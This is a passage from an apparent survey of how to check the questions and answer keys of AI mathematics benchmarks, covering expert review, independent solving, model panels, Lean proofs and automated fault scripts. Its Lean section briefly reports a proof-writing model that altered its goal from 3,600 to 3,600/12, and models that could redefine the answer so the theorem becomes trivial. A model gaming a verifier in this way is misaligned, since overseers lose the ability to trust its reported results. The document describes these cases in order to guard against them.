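The obvious remedy is to have every reviewer solve the question. *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 25 research-level problems. Two experts who had not seen the author's solution each had to solve the problem and reach the right answer before confirming it. They also looked for ambiguity and missing information, and judged the difficulty. This is a much stronger check than reading alone, but one expert estimated that a sample problem would take 40 to 50 hours. The invitation to *IMProofBench* reviewers gives an estimate of 10 to 30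 minutes for most questions. Solving can take about a hundred times as long, which is why it is rare in large benchmarks.

For Soohak, Son and colleagues decided that independent solutions were often too hard to obtain. Instead, an outside organisation examined a random sample of the questions and flagged about 5% of them. Some of the flags came from the evaluators' misunderstandings, so Son and colleagues treat 5% as an upper limit on the share of questions with serious errors. That limit is safe only if the evaluators missed very few errors. FrontierMath's problems also went through peer review, and the 2026 audit still found errors in 42% of them.

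### Choosing the reviewers

Reviewers may or may not know who wrote a question. For *ATLAS* (2025), a benchmark of about 800 problems in mathematics and the sciences, three anonymous experts in the same field review each problem without knowing its author, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. For *IMProofBench*, the invitation to review names the author, who can reply to the review and revise the question before the reviewer looks at it again.

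Hiding the author's name may stop a reviewer from deferring to a well-known mathematician, but it matters less than hiding the solution, at least at first. Open exchange between reviewer and author makes questions easier to repair, since the author usually knows what the missing condition should be. None of these projects tested whether anonymous or open review finds more faults.

There is a strong case for choosing a reviewer from the same subfield. When several *IMProofBench* experts graded the same model answers, those who had not written the question sometimes marked a correct solution wrong because they did not know of a theorem it cited. A reviewer could reject a good question for the same reason. But a specialist may fill in a missing definition without noticing, which an outsider would not do. *IMProofBench* therefore has a specialist check the mathematics and difficulty, and an administrator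 check the question against the guidelines.

A second reviewer should catch some of the faults the first one misses. If each reviewer independently notices a given fault with probability d, at least one of n reviewers notices it with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. With d = 0.62, the share of incorrect drafts that Zerr and Zerr's students did not accept as correct, two reviewers would catch 86% of faults (1 − 0.38²). This estimate is optimistic because reviewers are not independent: a well-hidden fault is hard for all of them to see.

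Reviewers also often disagree. For *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), five PhD students and postdoctoral researchers screened 5,205 questions on the mathematics of wireless communication and scored them on a five-point scale. When two of them scored the same question, they agreed on whether to include it 64.1% of the time and gave it the same score 32.5% of the time.

Even the 64.1% agreement rate is mostly what chance would produce. The reviewers voted to include a question 69.2% of the time, so two people voting at random at this rate would agree in 0.692² + 0.308² = 57.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here kappa is about (0.641 − 0.574)/(1 − 0.574) = 0.16, and the published value is 0.164. With agreement this low, whether a borderline question is included depends largely on who reviews it.

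Agreement can be much higher. Ten experts who rated 45 questions for *MTBBench* (2025), a cancer-medicine benchmark, reached an average kappa of 0.81. But other experts had already checked this final set several times, and the raters had only three options: good, in need of minor rewording, or inappropriate. The kappa of 0.40 in *IMProofBench* falls in between, but it measures agreement on grading models' proofs, not on reviewing questions.

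There is little evidence from pure mathematics on how often expert reviewers agree. In ResearchMath-14K, only one problem number appeared in the reviews of two experts, and they had described different problems. Anyone building a new benchmark could fill this gap with little extra work by having two experts review each of perhaps 50 questions and publishing how often they agree.

### Payment and access to models' answers

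A fixed fee per review rewards speed and pays the same whether or not the reviewer finds anything. At $26, a review that takes 10 minutes pays $156 an hour, and one that takes an hour pays $26. Paying for each error would reward a closer search, but it would also encourage reviewers to report trivial matters, and someone would have to judge each claim before paying. In ResearchMath-14K, 14 of the 19 notes were suggestions rather than defects. A reasonable compromise would be to pay reviewers for their time, plus a bonus for each defect that a second expert confirms. None of these projects reports trying this.

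Payment also affects what authors write. For Soohak, Son and colleagues paid between $36 and $3,623 for each accepted question, with higher payments for questions that stronger models failed. Contributors found that original contest-style problems took a long time to write and were less likely to earn the top rate than problems based on specialised papers, so the payments encouraged them to use the papers. Son and colleagues also banned some people for submitting questions written by language models, which the rules forbade. The Leipzig contributors were unpaid, which avoids these incentives but depends on goodwill.

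Letting authors see models' answers while they revise can help them find ambiguities and wrong keys, because a model works from the statement alone, as an independent solver does. When models disagreed with a Soohak author, Son and colleagues sent the model's answer back and asked the author to solve the problem again after a delay. This comparison of models' solutions with the authors' references led to 87 corrected items.

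An author can keep changing a question's wording until the models fail, which may make it more confusing without making it harder. Many Leipzig contributors revised their questions after seeing the models' replies, even when the questions had already passed. *IMProofBench* reduces the temptation to reword questions this way because authors can test drafts on GPT-5.5, but its performance does not affect whether a question is accepted.

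The other risk is that an author trusts a model too much. Soohak includes 99 questions that its reviewers had rejected as ill-posed, to test whether models detect the fault. GPT-5 did so in only 43% of its attempts, and the best model, GLM-5, in 49%. A model's confident answer is therefore poor evidence that a question makes sense. It seems safest for authors to write the full solution before they see any model's reply, as Soohak required, rather than afterwards, as in Leipzig.

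Every revision also needs a new review, because the earlier approval applied only to the old wording. This is especially important when a model makes the revision. When models repaired questions for *BenchMarker*, an automatic check found new flaws in 56–68% of the repaired versions, according to *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026). Experts did not confirm these flaws, so the true figure may be lower.

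## Verifying the reference answer independently

A reviewer can approve a question whose reference answer is wrong, so someone has to check the answer separately. The methods, roughly from weakest to strongest, are to reread the author's solution, have a second person solve the problem, have several models solve it, compute the answer with a program, or prove it in Lean. The stronger methods tend to take more effort or work on fewer problems, and all of them can miss errors.

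### Rereading the author's solution

A second reader who checks the reference solution line by line will catch algebra slips and obvious gaps, and is less likely to notice when every line is correct but the conclusion does not follow.

For the Omni-MATH problem of finding pairs (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n², the answer key lists four pairs but omits (9, 2) and infinitely many others. The stored solution takes the pair with the smallest sum m + n, with m the larger number, and correctly shows that n must be 1, because otherwise a pair with an even smaller sum would exist. For n = 1, the quotient (m² + 1)/(m − 1) equals m + 1 + 2/(m − 1), which is a whole number only if m is 2 or 3. The solution then concludes that (2, 1) and (3, 1) are the only pairs with m greater than n, but the argument covers only the pair with the smallest sum, so it does not rule out larger pairs.

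Ballon and colleagues found this error while comparing two automatic graders. They had read the statements twice but had not checked the keys. The graders disagreed on 338 GPT-5 answers, of which the team examined 100. Eleven of these cases came from a wrong or incomplete key, and three came from ill-posed questions that both readings had missed, whose ambiguity became clear only when someone tried to solve them. If the other 238 cases are similar, about 47 of the 4,181 items in the cleaned set (1.1%) are faulty. The true share is probably higher, because this count leaves out faulty items on which the graders agreed.

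### Having a second person solve the problem

Suppose the problem author and an independent solver each get 10% of answers wrong, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 items, both are right on 810, exactly one is wrong on 180, and both are wrong on 10. If they give the same wrong answer on one of those last 10, they agree on 811 items, and one of those 811 (0.12%) has a wrong reference answer.

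In general, if the author errs with probability a, the solver errs with probability b, and a share c of the double errors coincide, the share of wrong keys among the agreed answers is

abc / ((1 − a)(1 − b) + abc).

The table compares this check with weaker ones, again for 1,000 items of which 100 have a wrong key.

| Check | Keys accepted | Wrong keys accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
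| A reviewer sees the answer and catches half the errors | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |
| Independent solve, double errors always coincide | 820 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Independent solve, a tenth of double errors coincide | 811 | 1 | 0.12% |

Solving the problem independently catches wrong reference answers much more reliably than having a reviewer check the answer, even if the author and solver make the same mistake every time both are wrong. This is because a solver has to repeat the author's error for it to survive, while a reviewer who sees the answer only has to overlook it.

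The drawback is the number of disagreements, 189 in this example. The author is wrong in 99 and right in 90, so discarding every disputed item also removes 90 sound ones.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at the data company Scale AI made GSM1k, a set of 1,205 grade-school word problems, to test whether models had memorised the older and very similar GSM8K. Human annotators wrote 2,108 problems. After a first review, different annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the researchers discarded every problem on which the two answers differed, leaving 1,419. A final audit removed 44 more, and the researchers dropped another 170 so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

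The first review and the second solve together removed 689 problems, almost a third, which is a lot for grade-school arithmetic. If all were disagreements and both groups were equally careful, each group made some kind of error on about 18% of the problems. With c = 0.1, the formula gives about 0.5% wrong keys among the remaining 1,419. Model scores are consistent with a low error rate. Scale AI's *Math*, the company's page about the benchmark, lists a score of 96.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so at most about 3.4% of the keys can be wrong unless the model repeated the errors in them.

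Discarding disputed problems made sense for GSM1k because they were easy to replace. In a timed test, annotators solved an average of 4.36 of its problems in 15 minutes, so solving all 2,108 once would take roughly 120 hours. Two or three experts might need that long for a single Riemann-Bench problem. Research-level benchmarks have few problems to spare, and discarding disputed ones would probably remove the hardest first. Their developers instead need a third expert to adjudicate by comparing the two solutions and finding the step where they diverge.

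The solver should also write down an answer before seeing the key, work from the final wording, and avoid asking the author what a phrase means. An author's explanation clarifies the question for the solver, but the models tested later won't have that explanation.

### Mistakes that the author and solver share

The 0.12% estimate is too low because people tend to fail on the same hard problems. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 items are easy and 200 are hard, and each person gets 2% of the easy items and 42% of the hard ones wrong. Each person still gets 10% wrong overall, but both are wrong on about 36 items instead of 10. If they give the same wrong answer on a tenth of those items, 0.42% of the agreed answers are wrong.

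A shared misreading is worse, since two people who misread a question in the same way can agree on the wrong answer even if their mathematics is correct. On the RIMO question about the smallest non-prime n, an author and a solver who both forget that 1 is not prime will agree on the wrong key, 4. If both people misread 2% of the items in the same way and the earlier assumptions hold for the rest, about 2.6% of the agreed answers are wrong, roughly 20 times the earlier rate. Adding a third solver who tends to misread questions in the same way does not help.

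A solver from a different subfield or country than the author is more likely to read a phrase differently. Mathematicians disagree, for example, on whether the natural numbers include 0. It also helps if the solver lists every convention the answer depends on, so the author can check whether the problem statement mentions each one.

### Having several models solve the problem

Models can attempt every item at little cost, and an answer that differs from the key is a useful warning that the key may be wrong. Such differences led the Leipzig team to correct four answers, and Zhai and colleagues also had models solve problems repeatedly when they repaired Humanity's Last Exam. Agreement among models is harder to interpret, because they may all have made the same mistake.

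*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this happens. Four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved every problem once, without seeing the others' answers.

| Benchmark | Problems | All four models gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 674 | 4.0% |
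| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 0% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice in many subjects, with up to ten options) | 1,000 | 14.3% |

"Wrong" here means different from the key, and some of the keys may be wrong. The figures for GSM8K and OlympiadBench correspond to about 18 and 27 problems. Anyone checking those benchmarks should start with these problems, because four unrelated models rarely give the same wrong number by chance.

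Liu also gives a formula for shared errors. Let p be the chance that a model solves a given problem, which varies between problems, and let s be the chance that a failing model gives the most likely wrong answer. The chance that all M models give that answer is sᴹ times the average of (1 − p)ᴹ. If four models each solve 70% of the problems, s = 0.5, and the models fail independently, they all give the same wrong answer on 0.05% of problems. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the figure is 0.58%, more than ten times as high.

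Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more on wrong answers if they share a developer or are more accurate, so using better models does not remove the problem. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where the options limit the possible mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which covers questions about images, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, against an expected 26–27% if their errors were unrelated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%, and a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. Wrong answers to open-ended mathematics questions are more scattered, so agreement among models is better evidence there that an answer is correct.

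Running one model many times is a much weaker check. According to *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), a model's wrong answers can agree as strongly as its right ones. Liu sampled 12 answers from Qwen3-235B for each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The most common answer was right on 36.7% of the problems. Using the four-model panel's answers to choose among the same 12 raised accuracy to 56.7%.

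Agreement between a panel of models and the key is weaker evidence that the key is correct when the answer is public, since the models may have memorised it. A panel also cannot replace the key on hard problems. On AIME 2025, the panel's most common answer was right only 43.3% of the time, so dropping every item where the panel disagreed with the key would remove more than half of the test.

### Checking answers after the difficulty filter

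Many developers keep only the problems that models fail, as in *EternalMath*, which raises the share of items with wrong answer keys. Suppose 10% of 1,000 items have wrong keys, and models fail 95% of these and 20% of the rest. The filter then keeps 95 items with wrong keys and 180 with correct ones, so about 35% of the remaining benchmark has wrong keys.

The problem gets worse as models improve:

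| Share of sound items that models fail | Faulty items kept | Sound items kept | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95 | 540 | 15% |
| 20% | 95 | 180 | 35% |
| 5% | 95 | 45 | 68% |

An error rate measured before the filter therefore does not apply to the finished benchmark. If a reviewer who sees the reference answers catches half the errors before filtering, the filter raises the share of wrong answers from 5.3% to about 21%. An independent solve before filtering reduces that share to 0.12%, and the filter then raises it to 0.58%.

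Doing the independent solve after the filter also leaves 0.58% of the agreed answers wrong if the solver's error rate stays at 10%, but it takes 275 solves instead of 1,000, so it is the better use of a limited budget. In practice, the remaining items are harder, so the solver will make more mistakes. With a solver error rate of 30%, about 2.2% of the agreed answers are wrong, and the solver and author disagree on more than half of the items. The developer should budget for adjudicating these disagreements, since discarding the items would remove many of the hardest sound problems.

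### Computing the answer

If a question involves small whole numbers, a program can often check the reference answer without a proof. For the Omni-MATH item, it tries every pair (m, n) with both numbers from 1 to 50, skips (1, 1) because mn − 1 is then 0, and records the pairs for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². It finds ten ordered pairs, which are the five below and their reversals.

| (m, n) | mn − 1 | m² + n² | Quotient |
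|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 3) | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| (2, 9) | 17 | 85 | 5 |
| (3, 14) | 41 | 205 | 5 |
| (9, 43) | 386 | 1,930 | 5 |

The search takes a fraction of a second and proves that the key is incomplete, but it has to go beyond 8. A search that stops there finds exactly the four pairs in the key and would seem to confirm that the key is complete.

The quotient is 5 for every pair in the table, which suggests what the full answer might be. For fixed n, m² + n² = 5(mn − 1) is a quadratic equation in m whose two solutions add up to 5n, so any pair (m, n) gives another pair, (5n − m, n). Starting from (1, 2), this produces (9, 2), then (9, 43), and so on indefinitely. The stored solution used the same step to move from larger pairs to smaller ones, and its author did not notice that it also works in reverse. Proving that the quotient must be 5 takes a separate argument,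 which GPT-5 supplied.

One way to repair the item is to ask how many ordered pairs have both numbers at most 1,000. The answer is 18, and a program can confirm this by checking every pair, since there are now only finitely many.

Computation can also be more reliable than an expert's estimate. Another Omni-MATH item asks for an estimate of how many positive integers up to 1,000,000 are "almost-square", meaning that they equal a · b with a ≤ b ≤ 4a/3. The contest's written solution refines a rough estimate of 160,000 to 143,840 and then to 134,000. The answer key, 130,348, came from a short program. GPT-5 answered 143,498, close to the second estimate.

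A program can still repeat the author's mistake if its writer reads the question the same way. A program that searches for the smallest composite n will confirm the RIMO key of 4, while one that looks for the first n, starting from 1, that is not prime will return 1. The program should therefore follow the question's definitions directly. The programs in *EternalMath* evaluated formulas copied from papers. For the permutation network, a better test would be to build the network for n = 5 and compute its energy from the eigenvalues.

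### Proving the answer in Lean

*RePro*, published in September 2026, uses Lean proofs to check automatically rewritten problems from GSM8K and MATH. The method has three stages:

1. **Screening.** The language model Qwen3-MAX rewrites a problem without solving it. It then checks the new version and rejects any that is ambiguous, contradictory or unrealistic.
2. **Translation.** A second model writes the problem as a Lean statement. If Lean accepts the statement as grammatical, Qwen3-MAX compares it with the question three times, and the problem continues only if it judges them consistent every time.
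3. **Proof.** A third model, trained to write Lean proofs, gets up to three attempts, and Lean checks each one. Qwen3-MAX then copies the answer from the accepted proof, without calculating or simplifying anything, and checks that it is the quantity the question asks for.

One rewritten problem defines g(x) = 5x − 12 and asks for all real numbers x at which g equals its inverse. The Lean statement is that the set of all such numbers is {3}. Proving only that 3 is a solution would be easier but would not rule out others. Likewise, in the Omni-MATH item, Lean would accept a proof that the four listed pairs are solutions, but nobody could prove that they are the only ones.

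The method discards many problems, especially hard ones.

| Source | Share kept |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.3% |
| MATH level 1 (easiest) | 92.2% |
| MATH level 2 | 75.8% |
| MATH level 3 | 73.9% |
| MATH level 4 | 57.1% |
| MATH level 5 (hardest) | 33.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 problems |

Every *RePro* answer key that passed verification was correct, compared with 80–87% on MATH and 87–95% on GSM8K for three earlier rewriting methods. People also judged 600 problems from each of the four methods without seeing the proofs or the automatic verdicts, and they always agreed with the verdicts. Since none of *RePro*'s 600 problems had a wrong key, its true error rate is probably below 0.5%. These problems are fairly easy to judge, so the result may not carry over to harder ones.

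Many of the small models tested did worse on the rewritten MATH problems than on the originals. Qwen2-1.5B's score fell 21 points on the easiest level. Some models improved, often because the new wording was clearer. The released *RePro* data contain 1,313 problems with their proofs.

*RePro* kept a low share of hard problems mostly because it used small proof-writing models. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) describes a program that keeps a general model working on a Lean proof until a checker accepts it. With GPT-5.5, it proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a difficult American undergraduate competition, at an average cost of about $9 each. Finding a proof is therefore no longer the main obstacle for competition problems. But people had already written the PutnamBench statements in Lean, and someone checking a new benchmark would first have to translate each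 question.

The checker also has to confirm that the proof is about the right statement. The answer to one *RePro* problem was a landlord's annual profit, which the Lean statement correctly gave as 3,600. One proof-writing model that *RePro* tested changed the goal to 3,600/12 while writing its proof. Moalla and colleagues guard against such changes by storing the original statement where the model cannot access it and comparing each finished proof with it.

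### When the formal statement differs from the question

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the formal statement means the same as the question. Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers n, starting from 0, satisfy n − 5 = 0. The answer is 1. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so Lean evaluates 2 − 5 as 0, and every n from 0 to 5 satisfies the equation. A translation that uses natural numbers therefore has a valid proof that the answer is 6.

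In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for faults in five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings. Lean could confirm the fault for 398 of them, for example with a counterexample to the statement. The rest need a person's judgement, and the same fault can appear in several versions of a benchmark, so these counts are not error rates.

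Some faults make a statement impossible to prove. One problem claims that the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. But x = 1 and y = 4 is a solution with u = 2, and 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. The source had swapped x and u. Such a fault does little harm when Lean is used to check an answer key, because the proof fails and the item is excluded.

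Other faults make a statement too easy to prove. An early translation of a problem about repeating sequences required that no number smaller than N be a period, but it allowed 0 as a period. Every sequence has period 0, so no sequence could meet the conditions. The theorem was therefore automatically true, and a model could prove it without doing the intended mathematics.

Experts also make mistakes when translating problems into Lean. In October 2026, Moalla and colleagues reported an audit of Formal Conjectures, a collection of research conjectures written in Lean. They ran their program on 236 statements that the collection listed as open. It settled eight, two of them only after the statements were corrected. It also found short disproofs of several others that exposed mistranslations.

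| Conjecture | What was wrong with the Lean statement |
|---|---|
| Smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions | It left out the Hausdorff condition |
| Erdős problem 507, about the smallest triangle among a set of points | It allowed negative areas and triangles with repeated corners |
| Green's problem 16 | It asked for a single number, although the answer depends on N |
| Erdős problems 566 and 567 | It counted the edges of a network where the source counts its points |

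The Poincaré conjecture says that a manifold with the same overall shape as a sphere, in a certain loose sense, must be a sphere. Textbooks usually include the Hausdorff condition in the definition of a manifold, so mathematicians rarely state it. The condition requires that any two points have surrounding regions that do not overlap. A line with two copies of the point 0 breaks it, because any region around one copy overlaps any region around the other. The Lean definition of a manifold omitted this condition. This allowed spaces that have the right overall shape but are not spheres, so the Lean statement of the conjecture was false.

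Moalla and colleagues also found statements that let the model edit the answer. A model could define the answer as the unknown quantity itself, which reduces the theorem to "this quantity equals itself". The statement must therefore contain the answer key as a fixed value when Lean is used to check it.

Trying to both prove and disprove a statement exposes false translations, but not true ones that state a different problem, like the one with the answer 6. A model can compare the two texts, as Qwen3-MAX does for *RePro*, but models make mistakes. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) tested such comparisons on 98 items from three projects. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated some incomplete translations too highly, while GPT-6 Sol rated some faithful ones as incomplete. The paper recommends that a person confirm each match.

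That person is again relying on reading, which has the same weaknesses here, but some tests can help. Proving in Lean that at least one object meets all the conditions rules out an empty theorem like the one about sequences. Checking the formal statement against hand calculations for a few small values would reveal the mistake about n − 5, since n = 0 should not be a solution.

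## Automated checks for notation, rendering, missing content and answers given away

A problem with a sound question and a verified answer key can still reach the model damaged. Copying it from a web page can drop an exponent, omit a figure or paste part of the solution under the question. A script can check a whole benchmark for such damage in minutes. Developers should run one before the expert review, so that reviewers do not spend time on damaged questions, and again after every edit.

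### How each fault shows

| Fault | Example | What a script can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Broken LaTeX | A formula with no closing dollar sign | An error when the statement is typeset |
| Lost exponent | 2²⁴ becomes 224 | A power in the solution that appears without its exponent in the statement |
| Lost minus sign | x² − 5x = −6 becomes x² − 5x = 6, and the largest solution changes from 3 to 6 | An equation in the statement that differs from the one in the solution |
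| Stray characters | A web code such as "&amp;nbsp;" in mid-sentence | Web codes and unusual symbols |
| Missing figure | "The figure shown", with no figure | "Figure", "diagram" or "shown", with no image attached |
| Missing options | "Which of the following is prime?" | That phrase, with no list after it |
| No question | "Let x be an integer greater than 2." | No question mark and no instruction such as "find" |
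| Duplicate | The same problem from two websites | Identical text once spaces and punctuation are gone |
| Proof or estimate | "Prove that...", with the key "Proven" | "Prove", "show that", "estimate" or a scoring rule |

Compiling a statement means running the program that turns LaTeX source into a typeset page. A missing dollar sign usually stops it with an error, but some faults compile without one. In "Ann has $12 and Bo has $15", the two dollar signs mark everything between them as a formula, so the page shows "12andBohas" in italics. Somebody therefore has to check the pages as well as the error messages. Models read the source, not the page, and can often cope with a missing dollar sign, so compiling is useful mainly because an error often marks a place where copying went wrong and other text may be missing.

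Lost exponents are more dangerous because the damaged question still makes sense. If the MATH-500 problem about perfect powers loses its exponent formatting, 2²⁴ becomes 224. Since 224 = 2⁵ × 7 is not a perfect power, the correct answer changes from 7 to 0. The reference solution still contains 2²⁴, so a script can delete the exponent marks from the solution and check whether any of the resulting numbers appear in the problem statement.

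A duplicated problem counts twice. If two copies have different answer keys, at least one item is faulty, so a duplicate search can also find wrong answers. Overlap with text outside the benchmark needs a different kind of search.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar filters on a larger scale, applied to more than a million mathematics and science questions. The filters removed questions that refer to a missing figure, table or earlier sub-question, contain stray characters, or ask for several answers at once. They also removed any mathematics question whose key the grading program could not read as a number or formula. Reflection AI rewrote questions that did not specify the precision or units. If the key is 3.5 m/s and the precision is unspecified, a grader may accept 3.51 m/s one time and reject it the next. The same problem arises when a question does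 not specify whether to use 9.8 or 9.81 m/s² for gravity.

Cleaning can also damage exercises. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a set of applied mathematics exercises, uses a language model to strip hints, remarks and background from the raw text while keeping the mathematics. Its instructions include "Never return the input text unchanged", which pushes the model to edit exercises that were already clean. A safer instruction would let the model leave the text unchanged, and a script could list every number, symbol and condition that differs between the raw and cleaned versions.

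### The cleaning of Omni-MATH

In January 2026, Ballon and colleagues published Omni-MATH-2, a cleaned version of Omni-MATH with the same 4,428 problems. The work had three steps:

1. **Compiling.** They typeset every statement and used Python to convert the text to valid LaTeX. This meant replacing illegal characters, correcting dollar signs and deleting clutter. Some statements contained code to draw or load an image that the dataset did not include, so the first missing figures turned up here.
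2. **Reading.** A mathematician read all the typeset problems twice, checking that each one asked a question and gave enough information to answer it. Some multiple-choice questions had lost their options. In other cases, parts a, b and c of one problem were three separate items, and b and c lacked the background given in a. The mathematician searched the web for the original contest problem, or asked GPT-5.1 when the search failed, and restored what was missing.
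3. **Tagging.** Some problems still did not suit a grader that compares one answer with a key. The mathematician labelled these so that users could leave them out.

The team edited 647 statements (14.6%). It also tagged 247 (5.6%), which left 4,181 for ordinary grading. The 647 edited statements include both typographical repairs and restored content, so the count does not measure how many questions were unanswerable before editing.

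| Tag | Items | Why ordinary grading fails |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 61 | The original problem had a figure |
| Proof | 115 | The key says only that the claim is true, or "Proven" |
| Estimation | 54 | The contest gave partial credit for close answers |
| Should delete | 25 | The item is empty, a duplicate, not a question, or contains its own solution |

The tags add up to 255 because some items have more than one. A model that got all 247 tagged items wrong could score at most 94.4% on the original benchmark.

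GPT-5 lost the point on many items like the perimeter one, where it asked for the missing diagram. It said that it lacked information on 28 of the 61 image problems. Ballon and colleagues confirmed that the text of these problems was insufficient, yet one LLM judge marked all 28 replies wrong and another marked 27 wrong. On the other 33, the figure was not essential or the model made assumptions that let it solve the problem. Leaving out every image problem therefore removes some usable ones.

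The perimeter item is also easy to repair. Its stored solution gives the side lengths as x, x + 1, 6 and 10, so the perimeter is 2x + 17, or 23 when x = 3. Adding the four lengths to the statement would make the figure unnecessary.

Models lose points in similar ways on problems with the other tags. One Putnam problem asks for a proof or disproof of a claim about circles, and its key is "Proven: such a circle S exists." GPT-5 answered "True" and gave a proof, but the judge marked it wrong because the key also mentions the circle. On the item about "almost-square" numbers, GPT-5's estimate was about 10% above the key. The contest's rule deducts 65 times the relative error from 25 points, which gives 18.44, but the judge gave GPT-5 zero.

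One person did all the cleaning, and without a second reading we don't know how many faults remain. At least three ill-posed questions were left in. Ballon and colleagues advise developers to look at their data, because systematic checks missed most of the faults described in their paper.

*ProofGap* (2026), built from a well-known collection of analysis exercises, removes problems that depend on figures or outside information instead of labelling them, and splits independent sub-questions into separate items. Splitting works only if each new item keeps the background it needs, and Omni-MATH did not meet this condition.

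### Asking a model to check in five stages

Keyword searches cannot detect contradictions between a problem's conditions, but a language model can try to. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (Shen, Wong and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathQ-Verify, a method that splits the task into five stages and rejects any question that fails one of them.

| Stage | What the model checks | Example of a failure |
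|---|---|---|
| 1. Instructions | The text is a mathematics question, with no answer or misleading instruction in it | "The answer is x = 3. How did we get this?" |
| 2. Language | Spelling, grammar and LaTeX are sound | A formula with no closing dollar sign |
| 3. Single conditions | Each condition makes sense on its own | A square plot with an area of −325 square metres |
| 4. Conditions together | No conditions conflict | A prime number greater than 10 that is divisible by 4 |
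| 5. Completeness | The conditions are enough to reach the answer | The area of a triangle with angle A = 60° and AB = 5 |

Adding AC = 5 makes the last example solvable, since the area is then ½ × 5 × 5 × sin 60°, or about 10.8. For stages 3 to 5, the model first breaks the question into separate conditions and a goal.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on ValiMath, a set of 2,147 machine-written questions, each labelled sound (1,299) or faulty (848) by at least two experts. For comparison, the researchers also asked each model directly whether a question was correct. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy and precision.

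| Model | Method | Sound questions rejected | Faulty questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Direct | 307 | 266 |
| o4-mini | Five stages | 182 | 264 |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 389 | 328 |
| GPT-4o | Five stages | 273 | 322 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Direct | 405 | 252 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Five stages | 404 | 137 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Direct | 313 | 457 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five stages | 400 | 455 |

The stages helped most models, but in different ways. With o4-mini and GPT-4o, they mainly kept the model from rejecting sound questions and caught hardly any more faults. With DeepSeek-R1, they caught 115 more faults without rejecting more sound questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that often ignored the required output format, did worse with the stages than without them.

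Shen and colleagues measure the gain with F1, which combines the share of accepted questions that are sound with the share of sound questions that are accepted. On ValiMath, the change in F1 ranged from −4 to +6 points across models. The headline gain of 25 points comes from one weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, on an easier set of questions. F1 also makes both methods look better than they are, because accepting every ValiMath question would score 75.4%, more than several of the models achieved when asked directly.

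Removing one stage at a time from the o4-mini version showed that the language check matters most. Without it, the share of accepted questions that were sound fell from 80.9% to 74.5%. Removing the completeness check lowered that share by only 1.4 percentage points. It also slightly raised F1, because the check rejects sound questions too.

For a benchmark, the results suggest using the model to flag questions for human review rather than to delete them. Real benchmarks have fewer faults than ValiMath, where 39% of the questions are faulty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are faulty and o4-mini's error rates stay the same. It would flag about 34 of the faulty questions and 133 sound ones, so only one flag in five would be correct. Checking 167 questions by hand is still much less work than checking 1,000. Requiring three models to accept a question caught more faults, missing only 75 of the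 848 faulty questions in ValiMath, but it rejected 500 sound ones. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

### Searching for the answer

A script can catch some leaks by searching for the answer key in everything the model receives, including hints, labels and file names. It is safest to search the exact prompt sent to the model, because a programming mistake can send the whole record, including the solution.

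A plain search for "12" also matches 2012, 120, 12.5 and 3.12. The script should match 12 only when it is the complete number, with no digit or decimal point directly before it and no digit, or decimal point followed by a digit, directly after it. As a regular expression, this is `(?<![\d.])12(?!\.?\d)`. The pattern still matches 12 when a full stop follows it, as in "The answer is 12." The script should first remove commas from large numbers, or the pattern will match the 12 in 12,000.

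In *The Missing Primitive* (October 2026), Xing, Dai and colleagues ran a search of this kind. They took 182 problems from the verified version of Humanity's Last Exam and gave each a short hint that states the key idea of the solution. GPT-5.4 drafted the hints with access to the answer and full solution, and three experts reviewed them. After that review, the search still found the answer itself in 4 of the 182 hints, which Xing and colleagues then rewrote. The leaks were in the hints, not the problem statements. They could have inflated the scores with hints by up to 2.2 points, which matters because the study measures how much hints help. The experts also found two answer keys with corrupted text, which a script can often detect by trying to read each key as a number or formula.

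Text matching raises many false alarms on short answers. For example, the smallest solution of x² − 5x = −6 is 2, which also appears in the statement as the exponent. Text matching also misses answers written in another form. One of the 182 problems has the answer Q₈, a symbol for the quaternion group, and a hint that named the group in words would give the answer away without containing "Q₈". A script can convert fractions and decimals to a common form, but a model or a person has to look for synonyms.

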